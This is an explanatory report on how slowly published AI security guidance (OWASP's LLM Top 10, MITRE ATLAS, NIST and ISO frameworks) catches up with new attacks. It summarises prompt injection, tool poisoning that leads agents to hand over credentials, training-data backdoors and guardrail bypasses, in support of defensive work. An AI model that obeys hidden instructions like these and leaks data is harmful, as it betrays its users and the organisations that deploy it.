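# Keeping security guidance for generative AI up to date

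## What AI security guidance is and why it ages quickly

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. Most of them are built on large language models, which learn from large collections of text. Companies and public bodies now connect these models to email, databases and business software, so an attacker who can manipulate the model may also gain access to those systems. AI security guidance is any published document, binding or voluntary, that tells organisations how to secure AI systems. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* defines security in the ordinary way, as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, and counts unwanted manipulation of a model's behaviour as a kind of modification.

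Each edition of a security guidance document has a cut-off date, and attacks that become known after it are left out until the next edition. Practitioners often say that generative AI changes every three to six months, and many publishers take longer than that to release a new edition.

### The kinds of guidance and their users

A taxonomy is an organised list of named attack types. Researchers, testers and people writing other guidance use it so that they all call the same attack by the same name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains another, called ATLAS.

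Developers and managers who must decide what to fix first tend to use a shorter document, a ranked list of risks. The best known comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that relies on volunteers. According to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* (2025), the list began in May 2023 and grew into a project with more than 600 contributing experts, who also write checklists for IT staff.

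A control catalogue goes into more detail. It lists controls, which are specific safeguards that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check, such as a rule that only named staff may change a model's settings. RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists one such catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as a control framework. *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, from the security training organisation SANS, sorts its controls into eight categories.

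A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts through set stages of drafting, comment and voting. The main example is ISO 42001, on the management of AI systems, and companies seek certification against it to reassure customers. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is looser. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes frameworks as principle-based guidance, often for internal use, and standards as more rigid and open to audit, though it calls the line between the two very blurry. The report also describes how these documents are used outside security teams. Insurers can treat certification as a sign that a customer is worth covering, and a lapsed certificate can give them grounds to dispute a claim. American courts deciding what counts as reasonable care prefer free public frameworks, particularly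 government ones, so the report predicts that judges will look to NIST's framework rather than ISO 42001.

Organisations must follow the law whether or not they find it useful, and regulators enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is the leading example. Legislatures can also write a standard into law, for instance by giving companies certified to it a defence in court. Trout and colleagues warn that this could lock in a standard that is slow to update.

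Voluntary guidance can also be a living document, which has no final edition and which its editors revise continuously or at short intervals. The OWASP AI Exchange is one example. Its text is in a public code repository, and every page has an edit link.

### Four attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A user can type it in directly, or it can arrive indirectly in material the model reads, such as a web page. Axios' *Blink and your AI security playbook is out of date*, from June 2025, gives an example involving an AI agent, a system in which a model uses tools and takes actions over several steps. An attacker hides an instruction in a normal-looking email or calendar invitation, and the agent that reads it sends internal documents out of the company.

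The weakness arises because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it has to process in one stream, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an experiment in which every model tested was poor at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 scored 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

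Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters material in the training data, and the finished model gives worse answers, or behaves normally until a chosen phrase triggers the behavior the attacker wants. *OWASP Expands Efforts to Secure AI Applications* reports that criminals were already tampering with data they expected developers to use for training. They wanted to get past guardrails, the rules or filters meant to stop a model from accepting or producing harmful content.

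Most organisations download models, datasets and software packages that other people made rather than build a model from nothing. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker corrupts one of these and reaches everyone who installs it. Resilient Cyber's *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, a commentary on the SANS document, mentions hundreds of malicious models in Pickle files, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file.

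An injected instruction can make an agent misuse its tools, for example by sending mail or changing records, and do damage even when those tools work as their makers intended. Scott Clinton, co-chair of the OWASP project, told IT Brew that organisations were giving agents a lot of freedom and connecting them to older systems, with little experience yet of how such combinations behave.

### Where the three-to-six-month figure comes from

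The figure does not seem to come from any single measurement. The closest thing to a source is a statement by Trout and colleagues that the length of tasks agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities evolve "on a similar timeframe". The claim about task length is based on published measurements of capability, but the report gives no data for the claim about uses and vulnerabilities. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a model that can work unattended for twice as long may be vulnerable to the same injection attack as its predecessor.

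Recent releases suggest that AI models change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. By the time CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* covered a government statement of 22 June, the article's example of an advanced Anthropic model was already Fable 5. The statement came from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected hacking abilities that companies were then restricting to become broadly available within the year. The delay before these abilities become broadly available matters more to defenders than the time between model releases, because it determines when ordinary criminals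 get the tools, and it may well be longer than six months.

In their statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". This is an official judgement, given without a count to support it. Companies' own habits are even weaker evidence. Kyle Hanslovan, chief executive of the security firm Huntress, told Axios that his company made decisions about AI for six weeks at a time. He thought even that was probably too long, but said that changing course more often caused "whiplash", and wondered why anyone had ever thought a plan of more than six months acceptable. The investment firm NightDragon had a framework from mid-2023, and two years later one of its directors said it "likely" needed revision. *Why Your AI Security Policy Is Outdated and How to Fix It* (2026), a blog post by the training company Cyber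 Management Alliance, treats a policy as out of date after three months but gives no evidence for that number.

Some publishers have planned revisions at similar intervals. OWASP intended to revise its Top 10 for language models twice a year from 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company revises AIUC-1, its private standard for AI agents, every quarter. These intervals reflect the publishers' workload and markets as much as their assessment of the threat.

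Three to six months is a rule of thumb that fits some things better than others. Model capabilities, the products built on them, and the tricks that work against a particular model seem to change within months, but classes of attack last much longer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that prompt injection topped OWASP's list in two consecutive editions, and cites a 2025 finding that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. A document that named prompt injection in 2023 was still right to name it in 2026, although its examples may have stopped working.

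### Where the time goes

Guidance is delayed before anyone starts writing it, because someone must first notice the attack, and the people deploying a new technology usually outnumber those studying how it fails. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, appeared in November 2024 without authentication (a check on who is connecting). According to the survey, the first study of one attack on such tools came five months later.

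Experts must then agree that the attack belongs in the text. An attack demonstrated once may never recur outside a laboratory, and two groups may describe the same attack under different names. Participants at a NIST workshop in January 2026 raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy, according to NIST's summary. Clinton says OWASP handles the problem by having experts on hand who can publish first impressions of a new risk and revise them quickly, so readers get early advice that may change.

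Drafting guidance takes longer than describing an attack, because organisations also need to know how to respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that standards explain which requirements apply in which contexts and why. Otherwise, teams in the same company interpret a rule differently and leave gaps.

A draft then goes through comment and approval. NIST (2025) announced the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, on 16 December 2025. The 45-day comment period ran over the holidays until 30 January 2026, with the workshop in the middle. *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page from the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, lists the next status as "Reviewing Comments". Comment periods catch errors and let critics be heard. They also bring out a wish for stability, which conflicts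 with the need for speed. One theme of the January workshop was the profile's stability over time. An organisation that has just trained its staff on one version has good reason not to want another soon.

A web page can be published quickly, while a numbered edition may need editing, layout and formal release. Adoption is slower because a company has to read the new text, compare it with its own rules, buy or build what is missing and get approval. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that only 33 percent of companies had a formal plan for guiding staff through the change to AI, and that 29 percent considered themselves fully prepared for AI threats. Cisco sells security products, so the low figures suit its business, but they at least suggest that new advice often reaches companies where nobody is responsible for acting on it. A National Law Review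 commentary on NIST's draft advises organisations to revisit their AI policies and risk assessments more often.

Audit comes last and can keep an old text in use. Trout and colleagues observe that insurers' questionnaires capture only an annual snapshot. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on industry interviews, reports doubts about point-in-time checklist certification because it is too manual and too slow to update. A company that faces an audit, or whose insurer may refuse a claim, also has a motive to satisfy the edition its assessor will use, even after its own engineers know that edition is outdated.

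*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* adds up several of these stages. It counts 14 months from the release of the Model Context Protocol to the first government-level framework for governing agents, in January 2026. For earlier technologies its intervals are longer:

- SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form: about six years from the first description to the OWASP Top 10.
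- Smartphones: about seven years from the iPhone to OWASP's mobile list.
- Internet-connected devices: about four years from the Mirai attacks of 2016 to governance measures.

The comparison is rough, since one interval starts with a technical description, another with a product launch and another with an attack, but it suggests that publishers have become faster. The protocol's designers were faster still, adding an authorisation scheme in March 2025, ten months before the government framework appeared.

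### The average age of guidance in force

A small model, which is the author's illustration and not a published result, shows how two of these delays combine. Let D be the time from cut-off date to publication, and U the update interval, the time between one edition and the next. On publication day the content is already D months old. Just before the next edition replaces it, the content is D + U months old. Age rises steadily in between, so the average is

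average age = D + U/2

With D = 3 months and U = 12 months, the average is 9 months. The guidance is then one and a half periods of change behind if the field changes every six months, and three periods behind if it changes every three months. The table keeps D at three months and varies the interval.

| Update interval (U) | Average age | In six-month periods | In three-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
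| 1 month | 3.5 months | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60 months | 33 months | 5.5 | 11 |

The last row corresponds to the five-year cycle that Trout and colleagues think likely for ISO 42001. Three months is an optimistic value of D for a document that must be put to votes.

The same formula gives the expected lag between an attack's public disclosure and its first appearance in the guidance. If an attack is disclosed at a random moment, the next cut-off date is on average half an interval away, and publication takes another D months. This assumes the editors recognise the attack's importance at once, and any time they spend noticing it and arguing about it adds to the lag.

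If an organisation needs A months to put each edition into practice, the average age of the rules it works by rises to D + A + U/2. With six months of adoption, the average for yearly editions rises from 9 months to 15. Moving from yearly to monthly editions cuts the average in the table by five and a half months, but no publishing interval can bring that average below D. A publisher that already releases monthly gains more by shortening its review than by publishing more often.

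The model assumes that a document's editors update every sentence at each cut-off, but real editions carry old passages forward. It also measures age, which does harm only where the content becomes outdated.

### Whether the fundamentals change

Many security professionals think that most AI security guidance does not age quickly. In their view, principles such as least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its task requires) hold for decades, and only the descriptions of attacks become outdated. Ed Williams, who leads penetration testing at the security company LevelBlue, argues in *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones* (TechRadar, August 2026) that organisations face largely the same weaknesses as five or ten years ago: unpatched systems, poor identity controls, excessive privileges and insecure links to third parties. He says AI lets attackers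 find and exploit these weaknesses faster. He fears that boards will pursue AI-specific products while the old gaps stay open, and he treats prompt injection as an extension of familiar problems such as input validation (checking whatever enters a system). Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, likewise relies on an established principle, defence in depth (using several independent layers of protection).

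The official advice gives this view some support. In the same statement in which they warned of assumptions expiring within months, the Five Eyes agencies recommended reducing exposure to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents. They said these actions "are not new". SANS puts conventional access control and data protection first among its eight categories. John Flynn, vice president of security at Google DeepMind, told Axios that prompt injection and permissions for agents were new problems, but that a security team would still begin by asking which data an agent may access and how well its login is protected.

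The best argument for durable principles is that some of them work without knowledge of the attack. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to access non-public data, and to communicate externally or make material changes inside the organisation. If an agent reads strangers' email and company files but can't send anything out or change anything important, an injected instruction can do little harm however the attacker words it, so the rule doesn't need updating when a new wording appears.

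The opposing case is that AI is a different kind of system to secure. Vishal Salvi writes in TechRadar's *Why cybersecurity must evolve for the age of AI agents*, also from August 2026, that cybersecurity long assumed systems that follow defined rules, and that AI is changing this. To prevent SQL injection, for example, programmers can send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database does not confuse them. Language models offer no equivalent separation, so the old principle of input validation still applies, but the technique that made it effective is unavailable. Vassilev (2025) goes further in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, arguing that no robust set of guardrails can exist.

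Faster attacks can also make sound advice wrong in practice. "Patch promptly" is still good advice, but a control has to specify a deadline, and 30 days, which was adequate when attackers needed months to exploit a flaw, is too long once they need days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* describes many earlier assumptions about AI's ability to find and exploit flaws as outdated. Least privilege is similarly hard to apply to agents. A payroll clerk's duties are fairly fixed, but an agent told to "organise the conference" might need the calendar, the budget and the company's email account, and the principle alone does not determine how much access to each it should have.

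The two sides disagree less about principles than about how much principles can achieve. The defenders of fundamentals are persuasive about where an organisation with limited money should start, but their opponents are right that auditors check specific details, which go out of date. One response is to separate the lasting material from the rest. *Characterizing Security and Privacy Teaching Standards for Schools in the United States* (2025) proposes keeping stable concepts in the standards that schools follow and moving tools, current cases and other short-lived material into supplements that teachers can update more often. It names prompt injection among the topics that may change significantly. This reduces the amount of text that ages quickly, but the supplements still need an editor and a schedule.

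Trout and colleagues argue that AI standards must either set specific requirements and revise them as fast as the technology changes, or stay abstract and give users and auditors little guidance. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the company that sells AIUC-1, a standard updated quarterly, and the report discloses this conflict of interest. Their comparison of how standards treat hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, still supports the point. AIUC-1 prescribes particular filters and makes certification depend on passing outside tests. ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations, and its closest control directs organisations to define and document their own verification methods. That wording will seldom need revision, but it gives auditors no specific filter to look for.

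## Two attacks followed from disclosure into published guidance

The formula for expected lag assumes that editors recognise an important attack as soon as someone discloses it. Two attacks with known disclosure dates show what happens in practice. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model reads. On 1 April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning, just over four months after the release of the Model Context Protocol.

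Tool poisoning exploits the descriptions that come with an agent's tools. The model reads a tool's description to learn what the tool does and when to call it, while the user may see only part of it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, hidden instructions led an agent to collect credentials from the user's machine and pass them to whoever ran the tool. A poisoned description can also change how the agent uses a different, trustworthy tool, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists two related forms: a tool whose code secretly does something extra, and a tool that returns manipulative text after the agent calls it.

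### Dates in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file with a creation date for every attack technique, mitigation and case study, so its coverage is easy to trace. The table counts months from February 2023 for indirect prompt injection and from 1 April 2025 for tool poisoning.

| Attack | What MITRE added to ATLAS | Creation date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Entry naming the attack | 25 October 2023 | 8 |
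| Indirect prompt injection | First mitigations named for generative AI | 12 March 2025 | 25 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Mitigation restricting an agent's tools after it reads untrusted data | 29 October 2025 | 32 |
| Tool poisoning | Mitigations on tool permissions and human approval | 29 October 2025 | 7 |
| Tool poisoning | "Poisoned AI Agent Tool" | 30 January 2026 | 10 |
| Tool poisoning | "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" | 30 March 2026 | 12 |
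| Tool poisoning | Case study of the Invariant Labs demonstration | 31 March 2026 | 12 |
| Tool poisoning | Separate entries for the three forms | 31 July 2026 | 16 |

Creation dates can fall a month or so before or after publication dates. Intelligence Community News' *MITRE and Microsoft team up to address generative AI risks* dates the announcement of the 2023 update to 6 November, 12 days after the creation date of the prompt injection entry. An entry on poisoning the data that agents' tools retrieve has a creation date of 25 November 2025, but Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and contributes to ATLAS, counts it in the first update of 2026. But an October copy of MITRE's *Updates* (2025) already lists a form of prompt injection that has a creation date of 4 November in the data file.

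MITRE also reorganises entries, which can hide the earliest coverage. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* preserves an entry numbered between two others from late January 2026. The July 2026 file no longer uses that number and has similar text under a new one, dated 31 July. Anyone who relied only on the new entry would overestimate the lag by six months.

Indirect prompt injection entered published guidance quickly. MITRE based its 2023 update on recent cases and describes one in which malicious websites, read through a ChatGPT plugin, took control of a chat session and extracted its history. OWASP's 2023 list ranked prompt injection first, so its volunteers took at most ten months from disclosure to include it. NIST's taxonomy has covered the indirect form since the edition labelled 2023.

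Advice on countering the attack took much longer. When MITRE added the attack to ATLAS, the framework held 19 mitigations, all from April 2023, such as encrypting models and cleaning training data. In March 2025, MITRE added the first three named for generative AI: guardrails, written guidelines for the model, and alignment (training a model to keep to chosen goals and values).

Whether those three are usable depends on the reader. Alignment is mostly work for companies that train models. Written guidelines depend on the model following its owner's instructions over the attacker's, which prompt injection undermines, and a filter works only if it detects the malicious text. The October 2025 entry on restricting tools, like the rule of two, does not depend on the attacker's wording. It advises organisations to block automatic tool use, or require the user's confirmation, once untrusted data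 has reached the model. A team that consulted ATLAS in 2024 could have named the attack correctly in a report, but would have found no mitigation written for generative AI.

MITRE added mitigations that apply to tool poisoning three months before it named the attack. These entries, on tool permissions and human approval, offer real protection, since an agent without access to credentials cannot hand them over. According to MITRE, someone impersonating the email service Postmark used a popular agent tool to steal emails in September 2025, about four months before ATLAS first named poisoned tools. The tool had worked properly until it passed 1,000 downloads a week. Then its publisher released a version that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email.

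The publishing schedule does not explain this delay. In autumn 2025, about six months after the demonstration, MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at AI agents to ATLAS, developed with Zenity. They include finding out which tools an agent has and using those tools to send data out, but not poisoning a tool. The editors may not have noticed the attack, may have disagreed about how to classify it, or may have put other entries first. MITRE (2026) has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which shorten the wait for the next edition but not the time editors spend on such decisions.

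MITRE's older entries did already cover parts of the attack. ATLAS has listed the compromise of AI software suppliers since 2021, and a tester could reasonably have filed a malicious tool description under indirect prompt injection. The lack of a named entry mattered most to people searching for advice on this specific attack. They may still have trouble finding it, because PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS, shows no mitigations linked to AI Agent Tool Poisoning. If MITRE's own version has the same omission, readers who look up the attack will miss relevant advice elsewhere in ATLAS.

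Formal standards can take far longer. ISO 42001 was published in 2023, before Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack. Trout and colleagues think a five-year revision cycle is likely, which would put the next edition in 2028, about three years after the attack became public. Even then, the drafters might prefer general wording that does not name the attack.

### How far the two cases generalise

These two attacks show that a name and a usable mitigation can appear more than a year apart, but two cases cannot establish a typical lag. Both attacks also turned out to matter, whereas a random sample would include laboratory demonstrations that never led to anything, which editors were right to leave out, and perhaps serious attacks that no taxonomy has yet named. The full lag for an attack still missing from the guidance cannot be measured yet, so studying only the attacks that were included makes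 publishers look faster than they are.

The measured delay also depends on the starting point. Tool poisoning took ten months to reach ATLAS if the count starts with the demonstration, but about four if it starts with the Postmark theft. A publisher that waits for evidence of real harm before adding an attack would consider the shorter figure fairer, but a defender who wanted a warning before the theft would disagree.

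Other case studies in MITRE's file show how widely lags vary within one publication:

- HiddenLayer's demonstration that a web page could turn the personal assistant OpenClaw into a remote-control tool: 3 days.
- Exposed control panels for the same assistant, then called ClawdBot: 12 days.
- The theft of Claude's capabilities through mass querying, which Anthropic reported in February 2026: about five weeks.
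- EchoLeak, a prompt injection by email against Microsoft 365 Copilot: about 13 months.
- Storm-2139, a group that bypassed the guardrails on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service: about 18 months.

The three-day and 18-month cases both date from 2026, so MITRE getting faster over the years cannot alone explain the difference. Several researchers were studying OpenClaw at once, and MITRE added four case studies about it on the same day. When the editors catch up with older material, by contrast, a recent update can contain cases more than a year old. Case studies are also easier to add than techniques, because editors can describe a new incident in existing terms without first agreeing on a new category. The quickest case studies therefore show how fast MITRE can write up an incident, but not how fast it can recognise a new kind of attack.

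### Guidance that came early

Guidance can also precede the problem. OWASP's 2023 list named excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, before the Model Context Protocol existed and before companies commonly used agents. In October 2023, MITRE's ATLAS described how an attacker with access to a language model could misuse its plugins, the add-ons that then connected models to other services. As products changed, MITRE kept the entry but renamed it from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

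Excessive agency could appear early because it is a design flaw, so OWASP did not have to wait for someone to invent a particular attack. The flaw was also familiar from older software, and an experienced security engineer could have predicted in 2023 that a model with broad access to email would cause trouble. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match each risk on OWASP's 2025 list to established categories of web vulnerability. They connect excessive agency to unauthorised action, privilege escalation and two long-standing weaknesses: failing to check whether a user may do something, and failing to check who the user is before a critical action.

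Early advice like this is necessarily general. It covers limits on what an agent may do but not attacks carried in a tool's description, so a company's reviewer might check the tool's permissions and never read its description. Publishing early also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the advice. The Model Context Protocol still came out without authentication the following year.

### Gaps that faster updating would not close

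Lag is a delay that a later edition can end, while a gap is something missing from guidance for another reason, usually that the document has a different purpose or its wording is too vague to act on. Both can look the same to a reader who searches a framework for an attack and finds nothing. However, updates will not close a gap unless the publisher changes the document's scope or the way it writes guidance.

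Misinformation generated by language models, for example, appears on OWASP's 2025 list, but Singh and colleagues found no direct equivalent in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of underlying software flaws. They attribute misinformation to the way language models generate text rather than to the kind of implementation error the catalogue describes. More frequent editions of the catalogue would not cover misinformation unless MITRE also broadened what it counts as a weakness.

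*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to count such shortcomings. Five researchers audited three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They found 136 security concerns, recording one wherever a recommendation, followed as written, could compromise security, for instance by exposing sensitive data.

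The auditors worked independently before comparing notes, and dropped any item they could not all agree on. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. Four industry experts then validated the findings. The team rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and calculated several indices from the ratings. By these indices, NIST's framework left 69.23 percent of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80 percent of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

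Those percentages are shares of the auditors' own list of concerns, not of all attacks on AI systems. The ratings are judgements on short scales, so two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can support. High agreement shows that the auditors interpreted the texts similarly, but they did not attack systems built according to the frameworks to see which concerns led to a breach. The researchers also acknowledge that the British toolkit is meant to protect people's rights and ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI, not to serve as security guidance, but they object that organisations use them that way.

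The audit does not measure whether AI guidance is out of date. The team assigned each concern to one of four root causes: a vulnerability that could expose data, a control nobody can enforce, a process without enough detail, or an ambiguous specification. The four causes do not include guidance being written before an attack was known. Republishing the same vague paragraph every month would leave most of the concerns in place. An earlier study by Stevens and colleagues, which the researchers cite, found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards. The documents differ, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the earlier findings suggest that security standards had drafting problems before generative AI arrived. The audit ran from May 2023 to May 2024, so it provides little evidence about later editions or about agents.

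Cisco's comparison of taxonomies, published in December 2025, mixes lags with gaps. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* rates ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists, industry frameworks and Cisco's own framework on seven subjects. The ratings for the four named publishers are:

| Subject | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
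| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Several kinds of media | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

Cisco gives its own framework full marks on every row. It sells AI security products, so it had an interest in presenting the older taxonomies as incomplete. The choice of subjects also favours Cisco, because content safety, the life cycle, agents and several kinds of media are all among its framework's design principles. A comparison based on ATLAS's strengths, such as documented cases of real attacks, might have ranked a different framework first.

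Cisco's "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools also seems too harsh, because MITRE had added its 14 agent techniques by October 2025. ATLAS did not yet name poisoned tools, so "Partial" would have been fairer. The "No" for several kinds of media is doubtful too, because ATLAS has included an attack on a facial recognition system since December 2020.

Even with corrected ratings, the rows call for different responses. Coverage of agents was missing largely because ATLAS had not caught up, and MITRE reduced that gap over the following months by adding entries. ATLAS also has a gap in content safety (harmful or toxic material), because MITRE built it to catalogue attacks on AI systems. A newer edition will probably not help a company worried about its chatbot producing abusive text, so that company needs a second document.

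## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a ranked list revised in editions

OWASP's Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications ranks ten risks by importance, so moving one up pushes others down, and contributors have to settle the whole list before anyone can publish it. MITRE, by contrast, can add a single entry to ATLAS without changing the others. OWASP has released four versions of its list since 2023, at growing intervals.

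| Version | Published | Months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | – |
| 1.1 | 18 October 2023 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 18 November 2024 | 13 |
| 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 20.5 |

### Four versions in three years

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the software company Contrast Security, started the list in spring 2023. In the O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he recalls summarising research papers with ChatGPT and then asking it for a top ten in the style of OWASP's list for web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means* reports that he wrote version 0.1 alone over one weekend. OWASP approved the project in May, and the group gave itself eight weeks to finish a first version. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, Wilson says developers had so little guidance that the most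 important thing was "to get something out".

The contributors soon replaced much of the weekend draft. Five weeks after the launch, OWASP (2023) announced version 0.5, in which half the entries were new. The group then chose its final ten from more than 45 proposals. It kept prompt injection, training data poisoning and overreliance on model output from Wilson's draft, but dropped "inadequate AI alignment" and "improper error handling". OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August. Security Affairs reports that nearly 500 specialists took part, over 130 of them as active contributors.

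Version 1.1 followed in October. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), the team dealt with 35 suggestions, improved examples and definitions, and added a diagram. The ten risks and their order stayed the same. Contributors did not reconsider the ranking until the 2025 edition, fifteen and a half months after version 1.0.

In that edition, OWASP (2024) added two risks. System prompt leakage is the exposure of the hidden instructions given to a model, which many developers had wrongly assumed would stay secret. The other new entry covers vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations of text that a system uses to find relevant documents for the model. OWASP also widened denial of service into "unbounded consumption", which includes runaway costs. To make room, it merged model theft into unbounded consumption and divided insecure plugin design between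 excessive agency and supply chain.

OWASP (2026) posted the next edition on a separate resource page on 3 August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that when its author checked the list's main page on 5 and 12 August, it still showed the 2025 list and stated that there was no newer one.

### Why the intervals grew

Wilson said in 2023 that updates would probably slow to one every six to 12 months, with a more methodical process like that of OWASP's other lists and more data from real breaches. The 2025 edition took longer than that. Its organisers first planned it for early 2024. In April of that year, OWASP (2024) set a new date of 1 October, which the team missed by seven weeks.

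The April timetable allotted most of the time to reaching agreement. Contributors were to vote on the existing entries in late April, propose new ones between 15 May and 15 June, and vote on the proposals by the end of June. The organisers set aside July for counting votes and merging entries, August for data analysis and a further vote on the order, and September for editing and layout.

If OWASP closed the call for new entries on 15 June as planned, the cut-off for new categories came five months before publication. Editors could still update the wording of accepted entries in September. With D at 5 months and U at 20.5 months, the edition's choice of risks would have been about 15 months old on average, by the formula for average age, and more than 25 months old on the last day before OWASP replaced it.

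The procedure also helps explain why OWASP did not follow its plan to revise the list twice a year from 2025. The 2025 edition took seven months from the first scheduled vote to publication, so at two editions a year volunteers would have had to start each one before finishing the last. According to AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a page in an unsigned wiki, the project had circulated a questionnaire about a new edition by April 2026 but had not announced a date.

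Other work probably lengthened the second gap. In April 2024 OWASP widened the group's charter beyond the Top 10 to cover generative AI in general and resources for several audiences, which gave the volunteers more documents to write. For the 2026 edition they also had to collect and sort thousands of incidents, and Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the document grew from 46 pages to 122. A new edition was also less urgent than the first had been in 2023, because developers already had a usable list.

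### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

Until 2026, the ranking depended on contributors' judgement. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough incident data to influence the result. The new method had four steps:

1. Practitioners voted on the importance of each risk, as they had for earlier editions.
2. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.
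3. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. They found enough detail in 6,639 records and set aside the other 1,075, about 14 percent.
4. The project combined the two results, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

The project leaders gave the vote most of the weight because the list is a consensus product and one unusual year of incident data could distort it. They say the incident data, with a quarter of the weight, can move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the votes, but cannot change the whole list.

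The weights alone do not explain the final order. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's rank in the vote and its rank by incident count. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh by incidents, so its score would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it ranked second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks, perhaps each risk's share of the votes, or adjusted prompt injection's position separately.

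The classifiers sort incidents into predefined categories, so they may put an unfamiliar kind of attack in the nearest existing category or among the records with too little detail. This makes it easier to use incident data to correct the list's ranking of known risks than to find new ones.

### What moved

OWASP kept all ten categories from 2025 and changed the position of eight. The table shows each category's position in the three rankings, using its 2026 name.

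| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
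| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

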